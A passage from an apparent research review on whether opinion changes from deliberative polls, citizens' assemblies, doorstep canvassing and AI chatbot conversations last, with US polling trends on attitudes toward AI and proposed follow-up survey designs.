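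Individual opinions may become firmer even if the average returns to its starting point. In a Danish deliberative poll on breast cancer screening, Jensen and Hansen (2021) found that participants' answers to 11 of 14 questions were more closely related between later surveys than between the first two. Participants may have formed steadier opinions or remembered their earlier answers.

### Assemblies on wealth and climate

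Citizens' assemblies rarely have a good control group. An exception is the Good Council for Redistribution, which the heiress and activist Marlene Engelhorn set up in Austria in 2024. Its 50 members met for six weekends to discuss wealth inequality and decide how to give away €25 million of her money. The organisers chose them from a pool of volunteers by a lottery designed to match the population. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compares the council's members with a control group of 305 volunteers whom the lottery had not picked. These people had been just as willing to take part, so the comparison is fairer than one with the general public.

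Nearly all the volunteers already supported taxing wealth, so support had little room to grow, and it did not increase. But members converged on taxing only wealth or inheritances above €1 million. Right after the assembly, 87% favoured that threshold for a wealth tax and 77% for an inheritance tax.

The researchers scored people from 0 to 1 on whether they agreed with their own group's most popular design for both taxes, one or neither. Members scored 0.41 higher than the control group right after the assembly and 0.31 higher eight months later, so 77% of the difference remained. But the later figure comes from only 21 members. Its margin of error means the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 119%, and that range doesn't include uncertainty about the immediate effect. Still, the result suggests that agreement on a specific proposal can last for most of a year.

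Climate Assembly UK is a rare case where opinions kept moving in the same direction after the assembly ended. Six parliamentary committees commissioned it, and 108 people met over six weekends in early 2020 to discuss how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Elstub, Carrick and Allan report in *After Climate Assembly UK* that the share of members who were very concerned about climate change rose from 46% to 56% during the assembly. It was 72% in April 2021 and 74% in September 2022. In national polls, the figure was 52% in July 2019 and 54% in July 2022.

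The assembly had no control group, and national polls are a weak substitute because people who accept an invitation to a climate assembly may respond differently to later climate news. Many members also dropped out of the surveys, with 99 answering during the assembly but only 62 in September 2022. If about three in ten of the missing members were very concerned, the overall share would have been 56%, the same as when the assembly ended. Members who answered the later surveys had started out about as concerned as the rest, which makes such a large difference between the two groups less likely but does not rule it out.

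### What lasts besides policy opinions

The table groups the follow-ups by what they measured.

| Outcome | Lasted, at least in part | Faded, or did not differ from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on the issue | EU poll (2 months); voting rules (3 months); tax design in Austria (8 months); climate concern in Britain* (over 2 years) | America in One Room (10 months); most changes in Hungary (14 months) |
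| Knowledge | Denmark* (3 months); Austria (8 months); America in One Room (10 months) | Hungary (14 months) |
| Feelings toward the other party | | America in One Room (10 months) |
| Confidence and engagement | Voting rules (3 months); America in One Room (10 months to a year) | Austria (8 months); sense of having a say in Britain* (over 2 years) |

*\* No control group at the follow-up.*

Changes in opinion persisted more in the controlled studies with follow-ups after two or three months than in those with follow-ups after ten months or more, with Austria as the exception. Gradual fading could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the events.

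Knowledge gains have lasted better than opinion changes, though not always. In Denmark, participants' understanding of the euro increased more than the general public's, and the gain lasted at least three months, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*. In Austria, members were 31 percentage points more likely than the control group to know how much of the country's wealth the richest 1% own. Eight months later, the difference was 16 points, a retention share of 53%, but the margin of error included zero.

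In Hungary, participants still knew more after fourteen months than before the event, but by then the control group had learned about as much. Participants had learned mostly about legal rules and local industry, while the control group had learned mostly about unemployment figures, perhaps because the financial crisis had put those figures in the news. People who deliberate about AI could easily lose their advantage over everyone else in the same way, even if they retain what they learned, because AI is constantly in the news.

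Participants in America in One Room were no better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress at the end of the weekend event in Dallas, but ten months later they were better at it than the control group. The event had not covered this, so they probably learned it by paying more attention to politics afterward.

PolicyEd reports that participants' warmer feelings toward political opponents had mostly reverted a year later. During the weekend in Dallas, the Republicans with the strongest policy views had raised their rating of Democrats from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale, and the Democrats with the strongest policy views had raised their rating of Republicans from 8 to 24. Fishkin and colleagues point out that campaigns are known to increase hostility between parties, so feelings might last longer in a quieter year, but one event is too little evidence to tell.

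Gains in people's confidence in their own political opinions seem to last longer than gains in their belief that politicians will listen, which later events can prove wrong. In the poll on voting rules, the share who said they had political opinions "worth listening to" rose from 65% to 75% and was 74% three months later. Participants in Dallas also remained more confident in their opinions than the control group. In Climate Assembly UK, the share of members who felt they had no say in what Parliament does fell from 46% at the start to 25% by the end, but was back to 43% in September 2022. Meanwhile, the share who expected the assembly to have quite a lot or a lot of influence on government policy fell from 42% to 14%. Members who lost faith in the assembly's influence on Parliament were also more likely to lose their sense of having a say, though the surveys cannot show which came first.

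The Austrian assembly did not increase members' confidence in their own political abilities or in politicians' willingness to listen, either immediately or eight months later. Disslbacher and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the assembly was a private initiative with no link to government. The British experience shows that even a formal link is not enough if members come to think nobody is acting on their advice.

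Engagement can also mean changes in everyday behaviour. Of the 79 Climate Assembly UK members who answered at least one later survey, 91% reported at least one change, such as recycling more or eating less meat, and 49% reported ten or more. Sarah Allan, one of the assembly's leaders, writes in *Climate Assembly members think and act differently on climate, two years on* (Resilience, 2023) that the organisers had not asked members to change their behaviour. But the changes were self-reported, and the pandemic and rising prices would have led many people to travel and buy less anyway.

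## Why do some changes of mind fade and others hold?

Psychologists and political scientists have offered five main explanations. People may forget the new reasons they heard, or may never have thought hard about them. They may hear the opposing case, or return to friends and media that favour their old view. Changes of mind may also last longer when they come from correcting a fact than from emphasising a different aspect of the issue. No single explanation accounts for all the evidence. Forgetting and opposing messages have the most experimental support, while researchers have barely tested the influence of friends and media. Follow-up studies of attitudes toward AI are so scarce that the explanations' implications for AI are still predictions.

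### Forgetting the new reasons

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people answer a pollster's question from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than from an opinion they have already formed. *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, by Smets and Isernia, summarises his account of how messages supply those considerations. People first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then accept it unless they know enough to see that it conflicts with their predispositions, meaning stable traits such as ideology.

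A change of mind can fade because people forget the arguments that persuaded them or because they hear new arguments against. Suppose a woman can think of two reasons to license AI models and two reasons not to, and answers a survey according to whichever comes to mind first. If each reason is equally likely to come to mind, she has a 50% chance of favouring licensing. Reading two more reasons in favour raises the chance to 67%, because four of her six reasons now support licensing. The chance returns to 50% if she forgets the two new reasons, or if she remembers them but hears two more reasons against, which leaves four on each side. A follow-up survey would show the same reversion in both cases. Showing her the original message again could distinguish them, since it would restore the forgotten reasons in the first case and add nothing in the second.

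Forgetting could explain why the effect of the television advertisements in Texas mostly vanished within two weeks. It is a weaker explanation for newspaper opinion pieces, whose effects have lasted longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomised experiments on five opinion pieces, one with elites and one with the general public. The pieces moved opinion on their own subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. The developed argument in an opinion piece may be easier to remember than a slogan, but the researchers did not compare the two.

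In an experiment with 1,324 people, seeing the same frame repeatedly did not consistently strengthen its effect on opinion. This suggests that forgetting alone does not explain why opinion changes fade, since repetition should then have helped.

### Thinking hard about a message

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that people process messages in two ways. Those who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments and connect them to what they already know. Others rely on cues, such as whether they like the speaker. According to the theory, attitudes formed through effortful thinking last longer and better resist opposing messages. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that even brief messages can have lasting effects on people who think actively about them.

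The best-known test outside the laboratory is an experiment in Miami, published in 2016, in which canvassers tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Kalla and Broockman, the political scientists who ran it, reported three more experiments of the same kind in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019).

In Miami, the researchers first recruited 1,825 registered voters for an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or, as a placebo, one about recycling. Canvassers then knocked on doors unannounced. The researchers followed up with only the 501 people who came to the door, so both groups included only people willing to talk to a stranger.

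The conversations lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers told voters that they might have to decide whether to repeal a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider how that experience resembled the experiences of transgender people. Finally, they asked voters whether and how the conversation had changed their minds.

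The researchers surveyed both groups after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, hiding the relevant questions among dozens of others. The people who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly than the placebo group did. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference in acceptance was statistically significant in every survey, including the last, which 385 people answered. Because the first survey came three days after the visit, the experiment did not measure how much of the effect disappeared before then.

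Support for the anti-discrimination law followed a stranger course:

| Survey | Difference in support for the law, on a scale from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|
| 3 days and 3 weeks | None detected |
| 6 weeks, with "transgender" defined in the question | 0.36 |
| 6 weeks, just after watching an advertisement against such laws | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 0.30 |

The researchers suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know what "transgender" meant and so had not connected the law with a group they disliked. When the question included a definition, support for the law fell in the placebo group, and a difference from the treatment group appeared. Zaller's account would predict this, since feelings about a group can affect an answer about a law only if the question brings the group to mind. An effect that seems to have faded may therefore still exist but go undetected because the question is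 unclear.

The advertisement lowered support in both groups, but its effect had disappeared by the three-month survey, while the effect of the conversation remained. General forgetting is a poor explanation for this difference, because the same people kept one effect and lost the other. The evidence on the law is less secure than the evidence on acceptance, though. The differences after the advertisement and at three months were significant only in a one-sided test, a test only for an effect in the expected direction, and would narrowly have missed the usual two-sided standard. The participants were also unusual, because fewer than 3% of the voters invited had joined the first survey.

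The conversations in the Miami experiment combined so many techniques that it could not show whether effortful thinking made the effect last. In one of the later experiments, conversations that used only arguments did not change attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants, but otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories, without judging each other, reduced exclusionary attitudes for at least four months. In all, Kalla and Broockman sent 230 canvassers to talk to 6,869 voters in seven places, so the method does not depend on conditions in Miami.

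That result complicates the theory, because weighing an argument on the doorstep also takes effort. Personal stories may have made voters less defensive, or given them a memory of their own that they recalled whenever the subject came up. Deliberation also shows that effort is not enough to make an opinion last, though it may help. Participants in America in One Room thought harder about politics than most people do, yet their policy opinions had moved most of the way back within ten months.

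### Hearing the other side

Canvassers in an experiment usually face no opposing campaign. In a live campaign, both sides try to persuade people, so *Gay persuasion update* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, predicted that canvassing would have smaller effects there than in the Miami experiment. The post also quotes the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck, who found that only about 11% of studies on reducing prejudice tested real-world programmes, and that far fewer measured long-term effects.

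A later experiment on prisons supports the prediction. Canvassers held the same kind of long, personal conversation about sending fewer people to jail, and in half of the conversations they discussed racism explicitly. According to *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, both versions increased support for reform one week later. The effects had limited durability both after people saw a counter-message and after six months. People may hear more opposing messages about crime than about the subjects of the earlier experiments, or their existing views on it may be firmer.

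In experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, people who met opposing frames days or weeks apart mostly sided with the more recent one, because the effect of the first had faded. Their later paper, *Counter-Framing Effects*, varied the timing and repetition of replies to find out when they work best. People who were motivated to form a strong opinion from the first frame tended to defend it against later ones, though only under certain conditions. Opposing messages therefore seem to weaken opinions most when people formed them without much interest.

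The contribution of opposing messages to fading is harder to estimate outside these experiments. When a chatbot's effect on opinions about British policy falls by more than half in a month, some participants have probably forgotten its arguments and others have probably read opposing ones in a newspaper, but the follow-up measures only the total decline.

### Going back to familiar company

After a weekend of deliberation, people go home to the same family, colleagues and news sources that helped form their earlier opinions. If these influences pull people back, those whose social circle and news sources conflict with their new view should revert most. To test this, researchers would need to ask participants, before the event, what their friends think and where they get their news.

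In most experiments, researchers choose what participants read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let some participants choose their own information over the course of an experiment on health care policy. These participants kept the opinion they had formed from the first framing of the issue and rejected later framings.

When people choose their own information, they could therefore either undo a change of mind or protect it. Someone with an old, firm opinion probably goes back to sources that support it, while someone who has just formed a first opinion may look for sources that support the new one. The experiment is about choosing what to read, and friends may exert a different kind of pressure because disagreeing with them can strain the friendship.

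### Facts and emphasis

Some messages correct a mistake, such as the belief that we use only 10% of our brains. Others stress one side of an issue whose facts are not in dispute, such as the drawbacks of a policy rather than its benefits. There is good reason to expect corrections to last longer, because people need to remember only the corrected fact to answer a question about it. When people are asked about a policy, they have to decide which considerations matter, weighing the one that a message stressed last month against all the others.

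Comparisons between the chatbot studies fit this pattern. So do the deliberative events whose participants kept some of what they had learned after most of their opinions had reverted. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies or events tested a correction against a change of emphasis.

The doorstep experiments also show that an effect can last without a correction, since exchanging stories worked where arguments alone had failed. And someone can remember that a data centre uses less water than they had thought and still go back to opposing it, if water was never their main objection.

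### What changed the people who deliberated

Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll near Brussels, is one of the few events whose researchers have tried to explain changes in attitude as well as measure them. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants were surveyed at recruitment in April, at the end of the event and again in August. The last column shows how much the control group's average changed between April and August.

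| | Recruitment | End of event | August | Control group's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.64 | 5.79 | +0.02 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.57 | 5.97 | +0.01 |
| Fight climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.65 | 6.32 | +0.24 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 8.31 | 8.26 | +0.13 |

Participants left Europolis thinking immigration was a more serious problem than they had in April, but about half of that increase had disappeared by August. Forgetting would produce this pattern, because three days of talk about a subject make it seem pressing. But their opinions of immigration became slightly more favourable after they went home, which forgetting cannot explain, although a rise of 0.15 points might be chance. Concern about climate change hardly fell.

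Sanders tested five possible causes of the changes that lasted until August. The first was that people who agree to attend such events are easier to persuade. He could not test this directly, but giving more weight to participants who resembled the control group made little difference. The other four were learning facts, taking part in a good discussion, conforming to one's small group, and hearing clarifying arguments from experts, politicians, fellow participants or the briefing papers. If conformity were the cause, for example, participants should have moved toward their group's average.

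Sanders measured these four causes in nine ways and tested each measure against eight attitudes. Four of the 72 results were statistically significant in the expected direction, and chance alone would produce three or four. He concludes that the effect of the event was real but that none of his explanations accounts for it.

His measures were necessarily rough. A six-question quiz cannot capture everything a person learned in three days, and participants rated the quality of their own discussions. So the failure to find a link with knowledge is only mild evidence against the idea that facts make changes last, but it does count against the simpler idea that the people who learn the most are the ones who change their minds.

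Smets and Isernia used the same event to compare Zaller's theory with two rivals. One, associated with the political scientist Paul Sniderman, holds that predispositions affect how people understand a message as well as whether they accept it. The other, drawn from theories of deliberation, holds that people change because of new information and better arguments. Predispositions predicted attitudes far better than political awareness or knowledge did, among both participants and the control group.

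After deliberation, participants' attitudes on immigration became more closely tied to their general outlook on immigrants. On climate change and the European Union, by contrast, Smets and Isernia interpret the results as a real change of mind, toward more complex views. If attitudes last when they fit a person's wider outlook, this difference might explain why opinions of immigration held while support for fighting climate change slipped back. But some of the questions that measured outlook, such as whether immigration increases crime, are so similar to the attitudes themselves that a strong link is unsurprising.

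### People misjudge how far they have moved

People who change their minds by consciously weighing arguments should know that they have done so. Researchers tested this in two Finnish mini-publics, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. They compared the change in participants' answers to policy questions from before to after the discussions with what participants said about their own change.

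Only about a fifth of participants on each topic, nuclear power and immigration, agreed that their position had changed. Those who disagreed had still switched sides, on average, on 1.8 of the eight questions about nuclear power or 1.9 of the 14 about immigration. Those who said they had changed had switched on about three. Participants therefore had some sense of whether they had switched sides, but the link between switching and reporting a change was weak. People who had moved toward an extreme were less likely than others to say that their position had changed.

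Some of this apparent ignorance must come from the unstable answers that Converse described. A person who wavers between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" will sometimes switch answers without having changed their mind, and so is correct to report no change. Still, the results suggest that many changes during deliberation are less conscious than the theory assumes. They also cast doubt on studies that ask people whether a message changed their mind, such as the pilot study on catastrophic risks from AI.

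A change of mind could last longer if the person is aware of it. Somebody who knows that they have changed their mind, and why, is better placed to defend the new view when a friend disagrees than somebody who drifted without noticing. The Miami canvassers ended their conversations by asking voters to describe any change in their views, which may have helped the change last, but no one has tested this by running the same conversation without that question.

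### Changing a mind and prompting an action

An opinion can also fade after it has led someone to act, or last for years without leading to any action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

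The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, supplying information raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, while combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

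In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few points, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. The difference between information and the other strategies is stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things.

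Attitudes and actions may respond differently partly because the changes occur in different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and prompted action mainly among those who did. An existing supporter can sign without changing their attitude, so their signature is little evidence of whether a new attitude will last. Hackenburg and colleagues measured everything immediately after the conversation. In the earlier experiment on charitable giving, the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months, so effects on actions do not obviously last longer than effects on opinions.

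### What the explanations predict for AI

Many people start with weak opinions about AI. On Zaller's account, a message should therefore have a large immediate effect on them, but the effect shouldn't last any longer. Two new reasons moved the woman in the example from 50% to 67% because she had only four to begin with. If she had started with ten on each side, they would have moved her to 55%. In both cases, the whole effect is lost if she forgets the two new reasons. Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts rapid fading, at least among people who care too little about AI policy to think hard about it. The experiment by Druckman and colleagues suggests that effects last longer among people who go on to read about the subject, because the first message may influence what they choose to read. A study could test this by letting half its participants pick their own articles on AI after the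 first message and assigning articles to the rest.

Many people also use AI products every day, and each useful answer or mistake from a chatbot gives them a new reason to think better or worse of AI. Changed views about whether chatbots are accurate or helpful should therefore give way quickly to experience. Views about electricity use or the risk of extinction should be less exposed, because people can't observe either by using a chatbot. If this is right, regular users and non-users should keep different shares of a change in views about accuracy or helpfulness, but about the same share of a change in views about electricity use or extinction risk.

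New claims about AI appear every week, and some will contradict what a participant has just heard. Effects should therefore shrink fastest among people who follow the news but have not thought much about the message. News that supports the message can also shrink the measured effect, by persuading the control group.

Corrected facts may have less of an advantage on AI than on psychology myths, because facts about AI can go out of date. The amount of electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question may be different next year, unlike the share of our brains we use. People who learned one figure and later hear a different one could reasonably abandon both the fact and any opinion they based on it.

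One follow-up survey could distinguish between several of these predictions. Researchers would ask about a fact and a related policy, record how often each person uses AI and what they have read about it, and show a random half of the treated group the original message again before the questions. If the reminder restored most of the lost effect, forgetting would be the likely cause. If it did not, and the people who had read opposing articles had moved back furthest, competition would be the better explanation. The survey would also need to define "AI", since the Miami researchers found no effect on support for the law until they defined a single word.

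## How fast does public opinion on AI change without any intervention?

Public opinion on AI sometimes barely changes for years and sometimes moves by ten points in a few months. In the United States, general concern jumped in 2023 and has hardly changed since, while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months of 2026. Individual answers change more than the totals do. In the same four months, roughly a quarter of Americans seem to have changed their answer on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, though the overall result moved by only about 3 points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake any of this movement for a lasting effect of persuasion, or for the fading of one.

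### Repeated surveys

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on attitudes toward AI. A few American pollsters have since built usable series. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI does more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

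| Percentage giving the negative answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37* | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Pew, ages 18–29 | 31* | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Pew, ages 50–64 | 41* | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | | | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
| Gallup, ages 18–29 | | | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | | | | | 44 | 55 (March), 53 (September) |

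*\* Slightly different wording. Blank cells are years without a survey or a published figure.*

The share of US adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. From 2023 to 2026, however, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, but these figures are yearly totals that do not follow individuals, so a change in an age group could come from people entering and leaving it. The under-30s span twelve birth years, and newcomers had replaced three of them by 2026. For that turnover alone to raise concern by 13 points, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, so most of the rise must come from young people who changed their minds.

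In Gallup's polling, the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose nearly to its earlier level by 2026. Without a control group, a 2023 workshop that had no effect could have seemed to make participants lastingly more positive about AI when they were surveyed in 2025, and that effect could have seemed to wear off by 2026.

Answers to the questions also changed by different amounts over the past year. Pew's figure rose by 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which is within its margin of error, while Gallup's rose by 8. People can come to expect more harm without becoming more concerned. So the background rate of change on one question is a poor guide to the rate on another.

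Fewer polls have tracked views on AI regulation over time. In Fox News polls, the share of voters confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A drop of 3 points in three years is close to no change, although RealClearPolling presents it as growing doubt.

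Combining different pollsters' results can give a misleading picture of how opinion changes. The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January 2026, 71% in May according to YouGov (2026), and 64% in September according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Worry appears to rise and then fall, but differences in the pollsters' samples and methods could easily account for this pattern.

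### The same people, four months apart

Poll totals show only net change, so counting how many people changed their answers requires interviewing the same people twice. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center did this for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them (93%) answered again in June and July.

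| | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Average change in the same people's answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Annenberg measured stability with the correlation between people's first and second answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answer does not help to predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres. For comparison, it was 0.66 for a question about behaviour, how often people had used AI in the past month.

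A correlation of 0.64 implies that people's answers move a good deal. If the spread of answers stays the same, regression to the mean would shrink the gap between the most worried people and the average by more than a third within four months.

The intervals in the table also allow a rough estimate of how many people switched, because an average change is less certain when many individuals move in opposite directions. They imply that about 27% of the panel switched to or from the answer "too little", with about 15% moving to it and 12% moving away. This assumes that weighting the sample adds as much uncertainty to changes as to single answers. At that rate, about ten people in a citizens' assembly of 40 would switch on that question within four months without deliberating. Some would have changed their minds, and others would have been unsure both times.

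Annenberg's panel covers only four months. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers usually falls as the gap between surveys grows, so individual answers on AI would probably change more over the ten months or more covered by the longest follow-ups on deliberation.

### How far the wording moves the answers

Changing the answer options can change a poll result more than a weekend of deliberation does. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly positive, entirely or mostly negative, or an equal mix. Sixteen per cent chose a positive answer and 47% a negative one. About three weeks later, the options in YouGov's *AI* (2026) were "very" or "somewhat" positive or negative, with "neither" in the middle. This time, 31% chose a positive answer and 46% a negative one.

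Opinion probably did not become more positive in March. In January, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) had offered "very positive" and "somewhat positive" as answers, and 26% chose one of them. Some people with mildly favourable views must be willing to call AI's effects "somewhat positive" but not "mostly positive".

The direction of public opinion on AI varies less across surveys than its level. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, although the positive share was 9% in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offer a middle answer, and 34% in Quinnipiac's.

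Support for a pause in AI development depends heavily on how the pollster describes the pause. In April 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked about it in three ways and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked a similar question that played down the number of signatories and mentioned leaders who disagreed. It found 51% support and attributed the lower figure to its more neutral wording. That explanation is doubtful because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing statement and still found 60% support. The two organisations also recruited respondents differently.

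More recent polls vary much more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, asked about an immediate pause, while Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked about "pausing or slowing" in a single question. Common Dreams, a news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on a bill in Congress. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose one of four options.

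| Date | Pollster | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| August 2026 | Just Capital | Pause or slow down so that each release can be evaluated more carefully | 72% |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds |
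| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| | | Slow down | 47% |

The two September results differ by a factor of more than two, but they are compatible because Data for Progress measured whether people would accept a pause, while Quinnipiac measured whether they preferred one. Someone whose first choice is to slow down may still agree with a bill that imposes a pause. A deliberation that moved people from accepting a pause to preferring one would change Quinnipiac's figure but not the Data for Progress figure.

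Support for safety standards seems less sensitive. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slow development.

There seems to be no long-running series of surveys on pausing AI development that uses the same wording throughout. The 2023 AIMS survey, a national survey of attitudes toward AI, could serve as a starting point, since it measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning advanced systems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both kinds of measure. An election that changed people's trust in the government could therefore shift support for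 regulation even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

A follow-up wave must repeat the original question exactly, including its answer options. If the question changed, the comparison with a control group that answered the new version would still be fair, but the immediate and later effects would be on different scales, so their ratio would not show how much of the effect lasted.

### Have events left a mark?

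The release of ChatGPT is the most likely case of an event with a lasting effect on public opinion. Pew surveyed people two weeks after the release in late 2022 and again the following summer, and the level of concern reached by that summer has held for three years. The only evidence linking the release to this level of concern is the timing. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development and months of news coverage also came between the two surveys, and there is no similar public that missed them to use as a comparison.

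The events of 2026 had a less visible effect on answers to general questions. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, warnings about rogue AI agents made the news. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes how leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. That same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern. Both findings could be right, because news of a rogue agent may make AI's risks look more serious to people who expect no change in their own daily lives.

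Opinions on narrower questions changed more. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, while expectations of AI's impact on the country stayed about the same. Data centres were a prominent issue in the autumn's election campaigns, which may have increased opposition, but candidates may instead have been responding to a grievance voters already had.

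Pollsters could tie a change in opinion to an event more firmly by interviewing similar people just before and just after it. Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample from 16 to 28 June and the other half from 7 to 19 July. If people had been randomly assigned to the halves and a major AI incident had happened between the two periods, the difference between the halves would have measured its immediate effect. Pollsters still wouldn't know whether the effect lasted, because everyone would have heard the news by the next survey.

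### Forgetting or learning something new

Suppose a man comes out of a deliberative poll wanting to pause AI development because nobody independent is testing the models, and six months later he no longer wants a pause. He may have forgotten the argument, or he may have read that independent testing has begun. He has lost something he gained from deliberating only if he forgot the argument.

A control group cannot settle this, because it only removes the effect of news that moves everyone equally. The start of independent testing matters most to people who had wanted a pause because such testing was lacking, and the control group might not react to it at all.

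Researchers could separate the two by giving the original briefing to a random half of the control group on the day of the follow-up. This would show how persuasive the same arguments are at that point. In the invented figures below, support for a pause started at 50 in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The briefing raised it to 60 among participants, while the control group stayed at 50.

| What happened in the six months | Participants at follow-up | Control group, no briefing | Control group, briefed at follow-up |
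|---|---|---|---|
| Participants forgot the arguments | 54 | 50 | 60 |
| New facts weakened the arguments | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| The public heard the arguments elsewhere | 60 | 56 | 60 |

The later effect is 4 points in every row, so the retention share is always 40%. The first two cases differ only in the last column. If the briefing still raises newcomers to 60, the arguments are as persuasive as before and participants have forgotten them. If it now raises newcomers only to 54, new facts have weakened the arguments, and participants are where the briefing would leave anyone today. If it raises newcomers to 57, forgetting and new facts each account for 3 of the 6 lost points. In the third row, participants have not moved back at all, and the effect has shrunk because the control group has partly caught up.

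The design works best for short messages and chatbot conversations, which researchers can repeat cheaply. It needs large samples because it splits the control group in two and looks for differences of a few points. It also gives people a briefing that may be out of date, which researchers would have to correct afterwards.

Repeating a weekend of deliberation would usually cost too much, but organisers could ask participants at the follow-up to name the best arguments on each side and anything relevant they have learned since the event. A person who can still state the case for a pause, and who names a later development that counters it, has probably changed their mind because of that development. These answers should be treated with some caution, because participants in the Finnish mini-publics were poor judges of whether they had changed their minds, and people may be no better at explaining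 why.

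## Does it matter for public policy if deliberated opinions revert?

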